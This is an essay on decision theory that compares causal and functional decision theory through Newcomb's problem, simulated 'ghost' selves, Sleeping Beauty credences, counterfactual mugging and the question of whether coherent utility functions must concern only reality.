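If there is certainly one simulation and one real person, it is natural to split your credence evenly between being one and being the other. The right credence is less clear if the predictor may not have simulated you. Cooper and colleagues discuss a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, she simulates you and acts on what the simulation does. She is therefore right 75 per cent of the time.

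This has the structure of a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. An experimenter puts a woman to sleep and tosses a coin, then wakes her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails. A drug makes her forget the first waking. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, and their two main answers give different results in the coin-tossing version of Newcomb's problem.

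- **Halfing.** You were certain to find yourself in front of the boxes however the coin landed, so being there tells you nothing about the coin. You give tails a probability of one half and divide it equally between the real person and the simulation. The probability that you are the simulation is 1/4.
- **Thirding.** There are three situations you could be in: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. Each comes about half the time, so you give them equal credence. The probability that you are the simulation is 1/3.

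With $1,000 in the transparent box, both credences are far above the break-even point. A follower of CDT calculates that the expected payoff from taking one box is higher than from taking both, by $249,250 if she is a halfer and by about $332,667 if she is a thirder.

The halfer and the thirder choose differently if the transparent box holds $400,000. The break-even credence in being the simulation is then 2/7, which is above the halfer's 1/4 and below the thirder's 1/3, so the halfer takes both boxes and the thirder takes one. The thirder does better, because people who take one box receive $750,000 on average and people who take both receive $650,000. The halfer gives too little weight to the simulation's choice. If everyone in this game takes one box, simulations make one choice for every two that real people make, which is the ratio the thirder uses.

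This explains why Cooper and colleagues combine CDT with a general form of thirding. It doesn't prove that thirders are right about the probability, because you could keep the halfer's credence and change the decision theory instead. Cooper and colleagues start from a result about advance policies that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. If everything that depends on your choice does so through exact copies of you, then a thirder who follows CDT can always accept the best advance policy, which is the one you would have wanted to commit yourself to before the problem began.

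### When the other agent isn't a copy

Many predictors and people who think like you aren't exact copies of you. Cooper and colleagues asked whether a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who reasons as if such agents contained copies of her could still reach the policy that would be best to adopt in advance.

One of their examples concerns the twins Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each can stay silent or testify against the other. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, and a drug makes her forget the first decision. Her silence helps Dorothea only if she stays silent both times. Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea is better off testifying. But the twins think alike, so Dorothea treats her own choice as evidence about her sister's. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

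This formula also describes someone who simulates Dorothea three times, does what most of the simulations do with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. Theodora decides twice, so Dorothea can reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea. As a thirder, she is 6/7 confident that she is one of the simulations, whose silence may lead Theodora to stay silent. The best policy to choose in advance is to stay silent with probability about 0.88, and with this credence Dorothea can accept that policy while following CDT.

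Cooper and colleagues prove that this works whenever some number of simulations could produce the dependence exactly. No number of simulations can do that for some dependences, such as one whose formula contains a square root. If the dependence is continuous, adding more simulations can still approximate it as closely as needed. If it is also smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, they don't need to imagine simulations. Instead, they give you more credence in being something the more its behavior changes when your policy changes slightly. A follower of CDT can accept the best advance policy under this rule too.

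"Accept" here means only that if you expect to follow the policy, no other choice looks better. Dorothea can also accept a policy of always testifying, or even her worst available policy, which is to stay silent with a probability of about 0.36. So the theorems show that a follower of CDT can follow the best policy, but they don't show that she will. Neal's case with one simulation is simpler, because taking one box is better whatever you expect the other you to do.

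### Identifying with anything that matches you

Dorothea doesn't believe that her sister runs simulations. She only reasons as if this were true, and it isn't obvious why that should affect her credence about who she is. Cooper and colleagues could appeal to their looser standard, on which you identify with anything you expect to act exactly as you do. Their reason for this standard is that identification should perhaps depend only on how something behaves or functions.

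This would extend the argument for taking one box to many more predictors, but it is hard to believe. A correct forecast might be a single word in a notebook. You are reading the labels on the boxes and weighing arguments, and a word in a notebook can do neither. A functionalist can identify you with a simulation because it goes through the same processes as you, but the word records only their predicted outcome.

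Their formal definition is broader still, because it covers any part of the environment whose behaviour you think depends on yours, whether or not it is an agent. Suppose you think choosing to smoke would be evidence that you have the lesion. The lesion could then count as something you might be, and you would have a reason to give up smoking in case you were the lesion. But nobody should have any credence in being a lesion. I read these credences as a way to make CDT agree with the policy that would be best to adopt in advance, not as a serious answer to who you are.

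### The poisoned wine

Sometimes no credence about who you are will make CDT agree with the best advance policy. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who gives you a bottle of wine. She poisoned it if she foresaw any chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best advance policy is never to drink.

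Suppose you expect to follow the policy of never drinking. If you are the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real person will leave the wine alone whether or not it contains poison. If you are the real person, the wine is safe and you would enjoy it. So drinking looks better if you think there is any chance you are real. A follower of CDT therefore can't accept the policy.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating credence avoids this if it meets two modest conditions. It must give you some credence that you are an exact copy of yourself whenever there may be one, and no credence that you are in a situation that has no chance of arising. The second condition rules out refusing the wine on the grounds that it may be poisoned, because it can't be poisoned if your policy is never to drink it.

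The difficulty arises because the predictor always poisons the wine if there is any chance that you will drink it, and never does otherwise. If the chance of poison instead rose smoothly from zero with your chance of drinking, the best policy would be to drink with some very small probability, and a follower of CDT could accept that policy.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

The best-known argument that you might be in a simulation doesn't involve a predictor. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to simulate large numbers of their ancestors, almost none of those that survive want to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If many civilisations ran such simulations, the simulated people would vastly outnumber everyone else.

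He needs a principle about self-locating credence to get from these numbers to a conclusion about you. As Birch states it in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, if you suppose that a fraction *x* of observers are in simulations, your credence that you are in one should also be *x*. Elga recommends an even split to Dr. Evil, and this principle extends it to whole populations. If there is one real person in front of the boxes and one simulation of them, the principle gives Neal's figure of one half.

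Like Neal, Bostrom needs the simulated people to be conscious. Otherwise you couldn't be one of them, however many there were. He assumes that a mind could run on a computer as well as on neurons, which he calls substrate-independence. Yudkowsky's *Re: New website: The Simulation Argument* (2001), a message to a mailing list, quotes an exchange in which another member pointed out that the indifference principle depends on a view about consciousness. Bostrom agreed and said he didn't argue for that view.

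eva thinks you might be a ghost even if ghosts have no experiences, so eva can't use Bostrom's way of counting. An unconscious ghost isn't an observer in his sense. eva would have to count everything that believes it is having experiences, and the reader who pointed to the certainty of their own experience would not accept that.

Even if Bostrom convinces you that you are probably in a simulation, this gives you no reason to take one box. The people running an ancestor simulation probably aren't using your choice to decide whether to fill a box for somebody outside. As with Neal's worry about the missing participant, you may be in a simulation without being anybody's prediction. The break-even figure of 1 in 1,001 applies only to the probability that you are a prediction that somebody will act on.

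### Does it matter how much of a ghost you are?

In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, eva concludes that how much of a ghost you are "doesn't matter", "not even a little bit", because faint ghosts have leverage.

If a ghost's amount of reality is the probability that you are the ghost, the break-even figure shows that eva is wrong. Suppose this probability is 1 in 10,000. Taking one box then gains you an expected $100 from the case where you are the ghost and loses you an expected $999.90 from the case where you are real, so a follower of CDT should take both. The ghost's choice affects a lot of money, but never more than $1,000,000, however unlikely you are to be the ghost. At this probability, taking one box would break even only if the opaque box held nearly $10 million.

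In a related case, leverage does compensate. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations of you and follows the choice of one, picked at random. Your credence that you are a simulation rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but if you are one, there is only a 50 per cent chance that she follows your choice. These changes cancel out, so the break-even amount in the transparent box is $1,000,000, as it was with one simulation. If you forgot to halve your leverage, you would refuse $1,500,000 in the transparent box for the sake of $1,000,000 in the opaque one.

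Cooper and colleagues point out that a predictor can do anything with one more simulation that she could do without it, by ignoring the extra one. Your credence that you are a simulation can therefore vary without changing which policies you can accept.

But this compensation doesn't help eva. It shows that many ghosts can split the influence one ghost would have, leaving each with less. A single ghost who determines the prediction already has complete control over it, so making that ghost fainter can't give it more control.

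eva could rescue the claim by changing how leverage enters the calculation. Suppose the ghost has one ten-thousandth of a person's reality, and you measure the effect of its choice per unit of reality. That is $1,000,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 billion. When you multiply this by the ghost's amount of reality, you get $1,000,000 again, however faint the ghost is. Taking one box is then always ahead by $999,000, which is everything your policy gains through the prediction minus everything it costs in the room.

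eva's own worked example seems to follow this method. In a game that depends on a coin toss, eva gives each payoff a weight of one half because of the coin, and gives no weight to how real the agent making the choice is. On this reading the degree of ghostliness really doesn't matter. But you are now adding up the effects of your policy in both places, without asking which of the two you are. That is close to FDT, which eva wanted to replace.

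Alternatively, eva could count a ghost the same as a real person, however faint the ghost is. With one of each, you would give each a probability of one half, and the CDT argument would work as Neal describes it. But a ghost with almost no reality would then count as much as a person, while one with none wouldn't count at all. If a predictor idly pictured you in front of the boxes a thousand times, you would be almost certain that you were imaginary. An even split is plausible for Dr. Evil because his duplicate has the same evidence as he does, but a passing thought doesn't have any evidence.

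A follower of CDT doesn't need either change when she faces a thought simulation, because the credences of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 are all at least 250 times the break-even figure of 1 in 1,001. The changes matter only for crude predictions, such as a friend's guess based on a rough idea of your character. The chance that you are that guess is surely well below the break-even figure, so a follower of CDT should take both boxes if the friend fills them.

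## Choosing after an observation that may be false

In Newcomb's problem you can't see whether the predictor has filled the second box. In 2006 Gary Drescher proposed a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor works out what you would do if you saw both boxes full, and she puts in the million only if you would then leave the $1,000 behind. If you walk in and see the million, should you leave the $1,000?

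A follower of CDT takes both boxes. So does a follower of EDT, because her choice gives her no evidence about the contents of a box she can already see into. Yudkowsky and Soares think both should take only the second box. People who would take both on seeing two full boxes almost never see them, because the predictor foresees their choice and leaves the second box empty. They add that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before going in, since she knows that seeing the million would make her take both.

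### The model sees a box that nobody has filled

The predictor has to find out what you would do if you saw a full box before she decides whether to fill it. If she does this by simulating you, the simulation sees a million dollars that isn't there yet. If the simulation takes both boxes, she never puts the million in. She can't avoid giving the simulation a false observation, because she needs to know how you would react to something that hasn't happened.

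So a follower of CDT who sees the million can't be sure that it exists. Suppose the simulation is perfectly accurate. If she expects to take both boxes, the real person will find the second box empty, so only the simulation ever sees it full. Once she sees the million, she should conclude that she is the simulation and that leaving the $1,000 will make the real person about a million dollars richer. If she expects to take one box, both versions of her see a full box, and she can't tell which one she is. Taking one box is still the better choice, for the same reason as in the ordinary problem.

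The agent in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, when asked to imagine knowing for sure what is in the box, replies that it can never know this, because a predictor would have reason to model it seeing the same contents.

This doubt applies only to situations the predictor has a reason to model. In Drescher's version, she only needs to know what you would do if you saw that the second box was full. If you see that it is empty, you are probably real and may as well take the $1,000. But if she filled the second box only for people who would leave the $1,000 even when they saw that box empty, eva's agent would leave the $1,000 and take only the empty box.

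Yudkowsky and Soares think the transparent problem is equivalent to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She is very good at detecting lies. Once you reach the cash machine, you have nothing more to gain by paying. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to how the two stories are told.

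eva finds a ghost here too, but it is in your own head. To convince the driver, you had to predict what you would do at the cash machine, so at the machine you should wonder whether you are that prediction and still in the desert. This is much harder to believe than the doubt about a thought simulation. A thirsty person's idea of their own future is only a sketch, and it probably doesn't deliberate about anything.

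### Paying after you have lost

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor you know to be honest tells you that she tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so she is asking you for $100. If it had landed heads, she would have given you $10,000, but only if she had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet her again, and you didn't know about the game until now, so you couldn't have committed in advance to paying.

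If you had planned before the toss, you would have chosen to pay, because that policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. But now that the coin has landed, paying seems to cost you $100 for nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay, while someone using updateless reasoning pays.

eva works through a version in which you are an AI and your source code is public. You observe that you have lost the toss and that the predictor wants $*X*. Your decision procedure receives this observation in two places:

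- If the coin landed tails, you are in the real world and the request is genuine. Refusing saves you $*X*. This has a weight of 0.5.
- If the coin landed heads, you are inside the predictor's model, where she is finding out whether you would have paid. Paying brings the real you a prize of $*Y*. This also has a weight of 0.5.

You should therefore pay if *X* is less than *Y*. With Nesov's amounts, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, the same as for someone planning before the toss. But eva's reason for paying is that you may be wrong about how the coin landed. The argument doesn't rely on what you would have wanted before the toss, because eva objects to letting a less informed version of yourself overrule you.

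The weights in eva's rule come from the coin, not from the number of simulations, which prevents double counting. A LessWrong commenter suggested a mugging in which the predictor asks for $101, offers only $100, and runs two simulations of you. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But someone who has just heard that she lost could be the real person or either of the simulations. If she gives each a third of her credence, she might calculate that paying gains $100 with probability 2/3 and loses $101 with probability 1/3, and so pay. Her mistake is to count the same $100 twice, once for each simulation.

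Another commenter invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who *wouldn't* have paid the first predictor. No-mega also has to model you being asked for the $100, so if you might be a ghost, you might be one in No-mega's model, and paying would then cost the real you $10,000. With Nesov's amounts, paying is the better policy only if the chance that you are dealing with No-mega is below about 33 per cent. Other commenters replied that the first predictor has turned up and No-mega hasn't, but an agent that doubts what it sees can't rely on that, because it would see the first predictor in No-mega's model too. It needs another reason to think that predictors like No-mega are rare.

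### Benja's coin

In Benja's version, the stakes are higher and the coin has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. The predictor tells you it landed heads and lets you choose whether she will (A) create an AI that will look after humanity or (B) destroy humanity. If it had landed tails, she would have created the AI if she predicted that you would choose B, and destroyed humanity if she predicted A.

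Humanity has a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving if your policy is to choose B, compared with 1 in 1,000 if it is to choose A. This is so even though A is obviously right if you take her word for how the coin landed. Benja would choose B.

In 2010 Benja thought the only reason to choose B was that you would have wanted to become someone who chooses it. To illustrate this, Benja changed the case so that the predictor tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple if the coin had landed tails. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so you never had a motive to become someone who chooses B. Benja now thinks B is probably right even in this case, because the same program determines your choice whichever way the coin landed, even if nobody runs it for one of the two outcomes.

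Someone who reasons like eva could also choose B in the purple-star case, but they would have to doubt their memories of the night sky and every astronomy book they have read, not just one report about a coin. Benja's argument doesn't require anyone to have been deceived, but it assumes that a program nobody runs counts as making your choice.

### Whether a late Great Filter is bad news

Benja was partly answering Wei Dai, who had used a similar case to draw a conclusion about the future of humanity. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that something, which he called the Great Filter, stops nearly all lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter might come early, such as if life hardly ever begins, or late, if most civilisations destroy themselves. Bostrom hopes that probes will find Mars sterile, because if life had started there as well as here,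 that would suggest the early steps are easy and the filter is still ahead of us.

Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) disagrees with both of them. It describes a predictor who, a million years ago, hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press a certain button today, and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, she did nothing. If it landed heads and she had predicted that you would press the button, she set the device to destroy the Earth just after you pressed it. If it landed heads and she had predicted that you wouldn't, she set the device to destroy the Earth right then, a million years ago.

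Dai thinks you should press the button. Pressing it brings a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies, but if your policy is not to press, there was a 50 per cent chance that the last million years of history would never happen. Not pressing looks safe because the Earth is still here, so if you don't press and she predicted this correctly, the coin must have landed tails. Pressing amounts to choosing a late filter over an early one, and Dai concludes that it makes no sense to call a late filter bad news.

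Benja agrees about the button but not about the news. So did a commenter, who said that we should prefer a late coin toss to an early one, but an early toss we know we have won to a late one we could still lose. I think this is right. Choosing a policy means comparing what it would do in every case, including those in which you were never born. When you get news, you learn something about which case you are in, and a late filter means the danger is still ahead. Dai accepted in the comments that the claim might rest on a confusion about why we call news good or bad.

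### Two reasons for the same act

FDT, updateless reasoning and the ghost view give the same answer in most of these cases, but for different reasons. The difference matters when the prediction involves mathematics instead of a coin, or when there is no prediction.

| Case | CDT, if you trust what you see | Ghost view | FDT and updateless reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take one | Take one |
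| Counterfactual mugging with a coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| The same with a digit of pi you have calculated | Refuse | Refuse, unless you doubt your arithmetic | Pay, if you judge policies from before you knew the digit |
| A twin in a different-coloured hat | Take $1,000 | Take $1,000 | Send $1,000,000 |

In the FDT formula, an observation picks out which output of your procedure you are choosing, but doesn't rule out any possibilities. On seeing the full box, a follower of FDT asks what would happen if her procedure returned "both boxes" in response to seeing a full box. The predictor would then have left the box empty, so she is imagining it empty while she sees a million dollars in it.

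eva thinks this is incoherent. FDT agents choose well, on eva's account, but "they just have incoherent beliefs while they do it". They accept that the past has happened and believe what they have seen of it, yet they act as though they could still control it. If an FDT agent ever found itself in a situation that its own policy makes impossible, it could prove a contradiction, and its behaviour would then be undefined. A ghost can simply conclude that the situation isn't real.

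Yudkowsky and Soares had already given a partial answer. They treat an imagined scenario as a tool for comparing options, not as something the agent believes. An agent who believes that the box is full doesn't contradict herself by supposing that it is empty when she evaluates an option she won't take.

That defends her beliefs, but it doesn't explain how to fill in the column. For that she needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if her procedure returned something it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of them the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be true. But their formula works only if somebody supplies a diagram of how everything depends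 on the procedure's output, and they don't know how an agent could work out that diagram from experience.

Soares has since defended FDT with a joke problem in which you can have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict the problem's description of you, so the problem also needs to specify what happens if you take it. Soares argues similarly that if the driver is accurate and you imagine not paying her, you should imagine yourself dying in the desert rather than still in the city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered that this might just be false, since you are standing in the city, and Soares agreed that the objection was fair.

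The philosopher William MacAskill holds that if you are certain what each option will pay, you should choose the one that pays most. Leaving $1,000 in a box you can see into appears to break this rule. An advantage of the ghost view is that eva's agent still follows the rule, because it is never certain what the options will pay.

### Doubting arithmetic

One of eva's readers denied that ghosts remove the need for logical counterfactuals. I think eva can do without logical counterfactuals when the case involves a coin. A follower of CDT only has to ask what her own act would cause in each place she might be, and never has to suppose that one procedure gives two different answers.

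This changes if the predictor uses mathematics instead of a coin. Carlsmith describes a mugging in which the predictor looks at a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, she asks you for $1,000. If it is even, she gives you $1 million, provided you would have paid had it been odd. If you have only her word that the digit is odd, you can doubt it just as you would doubt her report of a coin flip.

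But suppose you have calculated the digit yourself and checked your work. An accurate model of you would do the same calculation, so it could conclude that an even digit is odd only if the predictor interfered with its arithmetic. Eva's argument therefore gives you a reason to pay only if you take seriously the possibility that somebody has interfered with yours. If you are sure of your arithmetic, the only version of you who would benefit from your paying is in a world where pi has a different digit, and reasoning about that world again requires logical counterfactuals.

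An updateless reasoner who judges policies from before they knew the digit will pay. Carlsmith objects that nobody has said how far back to go. You could ignore what you learned this morning, or everything you have learned since childhood, and the best policy may depend on where you start.

### When you know which copy you are

Carlsmith rejects CDT, and he doesn't think that doubts about who you are can save it.

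He begins with a simulation that cares only about itself. The predictor will switch it off as soon as it has chosen, so it doesn't care what goes in the box. Suppose you are just as selfish, think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and are 99 per cent sure that both will take two boxes. If you are the simulation, you get nothing either way. If you are real, you can expect $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from two. The even chance that you are the simulation halves these amounts to $5,000 and $5,500, so you do better by taking two boxes. The argument for taking one box therefore applies only to agents who care about the real person.

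In Carlsmith's main example, which has no predictor, somebody copies a deterministic AI and puts the two copies in identical rooms, far apart. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. The copies are certain to make the same choice, so both will get $1,000,000 or both will get $1,000. CDT recommends taking the $1,000 because neither copy can affect what the other does, but Carlsmith finds this recommendation "totally crazy".

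Being unsure which copy you are makes no difference, because whichever you are, the million goes to the other copy. An agent that cared about both copies would send the money, but only out of ordinary generosity.

Carlsmith then also removes the uncertainty about which of the two you are, by giving you a blue hat and your copy a red one. You want to build flourishing utopias, but whoever made the copy changed its values so that it wants to make paperclips, and you have no wish to help it. The two of you still reason so similarly that your choices are very likely to match, and he thinks you should still cooperate if the benefit is large enough.

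The ghost view doesn't help here, because neither copy is predicting the other. There is no model for you to be, and nothing you do affects the other room. If your copy were predicting you and acting on the prediction, you could doubt the colour of your hat, because its model of you would have a blue hat too. As things are, a causal reasoner who is open to being a ghost takes the $1,000, and so does the copy. Followers of FDT send the million, as long as the differences between the two copies don't change how they reach this decision.

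You might respond that taking the $1,000 is correct and the copies are unlucky to be facing each other. That would be consistent, but it gives up eva's claim that ghosts can produce the behaviour people wanted from FDT, since ghosts produce it only when somebody acts on a prediction.

Carlsmith also says that suspecting he is a simulation isn't what makes him want to take one box. He imagines playing Newcomb's problem with toy money as often as he likes. Whatever tricks he tries, the opaque box is full whenever he takes only that box and empty whenever he takes both. By the time he played for real money, he would feel that he knew how the game worked. This explains what persuades him, but it doesn't show that anyone who suspects they are a simulation is wrong. He also admits that to predict him despite his tricks, the predictor would probably need an extremely detailed model of him, which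 is the kind most likely to have experiences.

### Whether a decision theory needs a list of conscious beings

Whether you might be the model seems to depend on which models are conscious. Two writers on LessWrong disagreed about whether a decision theory should take a model's consciousness as an input.

One of them wanted a theory that would accept any list of conscious beings. If you later changed your mind about consciousness, you would only need to change the list. Perhaps a predictor can foresee your choice perfectly from a few general facts about you, without creating anyone you could be.

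The critic of this proposal thought that a decision theory shouldn't rely on a theory of consciousness, but only on whether a prediction depends on what you choose. The critic was tempted to go further and say that you are somewhere in the computation behind anything that depends on your choice, and that there is nothing more to the question of where you might be. On that view, whether the model is made of silicon or neurons would matter no more than whether the boxes are on a wooden or metal table.

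The advocate of the list also pointed out that a predictor could run one simulation and use it for any number of identical games. The critic replied that the calculation still favors taking one box. Suppose there is one simulation and a million real players exactly like you, and you care about them all equally. Your credence that you are the simulation is only about one in a million, but the simulation's choice determines what goes in a million boxes. Weighted by your credence in each case, taking one box gains about $1,000,000 from the case where you are the simulation and loses just under $1,000 from the case where you are real.

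The hardest case for the critic involved an asteroid. Suppose a reliable predictor tells you that the direction you are about to turn your head matches the orbit of a particular asteroid. What you know about the orbit now depends on what you do, but you surely aren't inside an asteroid. The critic answered that the predictor must have worked out what you would do and then looked for a matching asteroid, so the copy of you is in the predictor's calculation. This explains the match, but you already know which asteroid it is, and its orbit won't change when you turn your head. The critic admitted that the case was difficult and ended by asking what it means for something to "vary with" your choice, which FDT also has to explain.

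eva sides mostly with the critic, since a ghost needs only to believe that it has experiences. But a causal reasoner who suspects she is a ghost must still decide which things she could be, and how likely she is to be each of them. A follower of FDT can skip that step. If the predictor's forecast depends on her procedure, she takes one box whether or not the model that produced the forecast was conscious.

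## Whether a coherent utility function can refer only to reality

eva's causal reasoner has a reason to take one box only if, as a ghost, she would want the real person to have the million. One of eva's readers doubted that a ghost would. A predictor who wanted you to cooperate could reward or punish her simulation of you directly, and a ghost that suspected this might care more about its own treatment than about anything outside.

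*Decision Theory but also Ghosts* assumed that utility functions concern only reality. In reply to this reader, eva called the complaint valid and guessed that a utility function has to be about reality to be coherent, because an agent that pursues "unreal rewards" will never receive any other kind. But eva admitted that the argument also has to convince the ghost, who has more confidence in her own reality.

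eva's guess could mean at least three things. On a formal reading, the rules that make preferences coherent exclude preferences about unreal things. On a practical reading, an agent can have such preferences but will do badly. On a metaphysical reading nobody can have them, because there is nothing unreal to care about.

### What the axioms require

The standard account of coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules, called axioms, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. There are four axioms in the usual presentation:

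- **Completeness.** Given any two options, you prefer one of them or are indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A for you, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B is between A and C in your ranking, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good for you as B.
- **Independence.** If you prefer C to B, you also prefer a ticket with some chance of winning C to an otherwise identical ticket with the same chance of winning B.

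None of the axioms that make a utility function coherent mentions reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to measure someone's utilities with a choice of holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that offers a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

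The procedure works just as well for a ghost that cares only about what happens inside the simulation. Its best outcome might be a simulated bar of chocolate and its worst a simulated toothache, with being switched off at once by the predictor somewhere in between. If it is indifferent between being switched off and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the chocolate and a 1/4 chance of the toothache, then being switched off has a utility of 3/4. This ghost can satisfy all four axioms without caring about the real person's money.

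Preferences over a mix of real and simulated outcomes may be incomplete, because it is hard to say how a simulated toothache compares with a real $1,000. Preferences over real outcomes alone can have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether you must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require an opinion about every pair. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that you could fill in the gaps without breaking the other rules of rational preference.

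Transitivity could fail if you compared different pairs of options by different standards. Someone choosing among three cars might compare A with B by speed, B with C by safety, and C with A by beauty, and end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A ghost that judged some pairs by money and others by comfort could do the same, but so could anyone who cares about more than one thing. The ghost can avoid this by deciding how much each thing matters.

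### A simulation is part of the world

Even if coherent agents could care only about reality, it wouldn't follow that a ghost should care about the money. Whether the process in the predictor's computer includes a toothache is as much a fact about the world as whether the box contains money. If functionalists are right, the pleasure of eating simulated chocolate is real, so a ghost that wants this pleasure has a preference about reality.

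eva's warning about unreal rewards does apply to some of the things a ghost might want. Suppose you plan to spend your winnings on a house by the sea. The ghost has the same plan, but the predictor is simulating only one room for ten minutes, so there is no simulated house for it to buy. If it takes both boxes for the sake of the house, it will get nothing. The pleasure of the chocolate is different, because the computer actually produces it.

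"Unreal rewards" covers both rewards that exist only inside a simulation and rewards that don't exist anywhere. A ghost that expects to receive the second kind is wrong about what will happen, but its preferences may still be coherent.

### Outcomes that never happened

The independence axiom comes closest to supporting eva, because some of its defenders justify it by saying that only what actually happens matters. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) examines two cases in which that claim seems wrong.

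In one case, a hospital has a single kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. Most people think it is better to draw lots than to just pick one of them, so that the patient who dies will at least have had a chance. But the expected utility of drawing lots is the average of the utilities of Ann getting the kidney and Bob getting it. An average of two numbers can't be higher than both, so no utility function over these two outcomes can rank the lottery above both.

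The other case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets, and you have two separate choices to make:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| First choice, safe | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| Second choice, safer | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to pick the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, which violates independence. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so they shouldn't affect your decision. If you cover up that column, the two choices are identical. One common explanation is regret, since going home with nothing feels worse if you could have had £2,400 for certain, whereas in the second choice you would probably have got nothing anyway.

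In both cases, what could have happened affects how good or bad the actual outcome is. The economist Paul Samuelson thought it shouldn't. If a coin lands heads, it doesn't land tails, so he saw no reason why your view of what you get on heads should be "contaminated" by what you would have got on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson call the underlying assumption, that only the actual world matters, ethical actualism. This assumption is close to what eva says about utility functions.

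They argue that Samuelson's defence fails because ethical actualism doesn't imply separability, the condition on preferences that the independence axiom expresses. Maximising expected utility requires both ethical actualism and separability. They find this combination unreasonable and conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility in the standard sense.

Bradley and Stefánsson's alternative extends Jeffrey's theory, which assigns a desirability to any statement that might be true. A statement's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson add statements about what would have happened. Suppose you give a desirability of 10 to "one patient gets the kidney, and the other would have got it if the draw had gone differently", and 8 to "one patient gets the kidney, and the other never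 had a chance". Drawing lots is then worth 10 whoever wins, and giving the kidney away directly is worth 8. You still choose the option you value most, but its value to you depends on what would have happened as well as on who gets the kidney.

You could also keep all four axioms by describing the outcomes more fully. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her", then preferring the draw doesn't violate independence. The axioms rule out caring about what might have been only if your description of the outcomes already leaves it out, and they don't determine how you describe outcomes. A defender of eva could reply that a fair draw is part of what actually happened, but if a preference for fair chances counts as a preference about reality, it is hard to think of a preference that doesn't.

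Updateless reasoning provides another example. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays even after the coin lands tails, because she still puts half her weight on the branch where it landed heads, which never happened. If her weights express what she cares about, she cares about something that isn't actual.

She values each branch separately and adds up the results, so she respects separability. The people who want the hospital to draw lots don't, because they think that what might have happened changes the value of what did. But she rejects ethical actualism, because she goes on counting a branch after learning that it didn't occur. Her preferences among policies are those of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who hasn't yet seen the coin land. eva's complaint about being overruled by a less informed self is a reason to dislike her policy, but it doesn't show that her preferences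 contradict each other.

### Who decides whether an agent has done badly

eva's remark that unreal motives bring only unreal rewards sounds like a practical warning. The usual practical argument for coherence is the money pump. Suppose you have A, would happily swap it for B, would happily swap B for C, and would then pay a dollar to swap C for A. After three trades you have what you started with and a dollar less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as being worse off "by your own lights", and the argument needs those words. You would be the one complaining.

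A ghost that wants simulated chocolate and gets it has got what it wanted. Suppose the predictor gives the real person's simulation an hour of bliss if it takes both boxes. A selfish ghost takes both and enjoys the hour, and the real person gets $1,000 instead of a million. This outcome is bad by the real person's standards but good by the ghost's, so calling it a failure assumes that the real person's standards are the ones that count.

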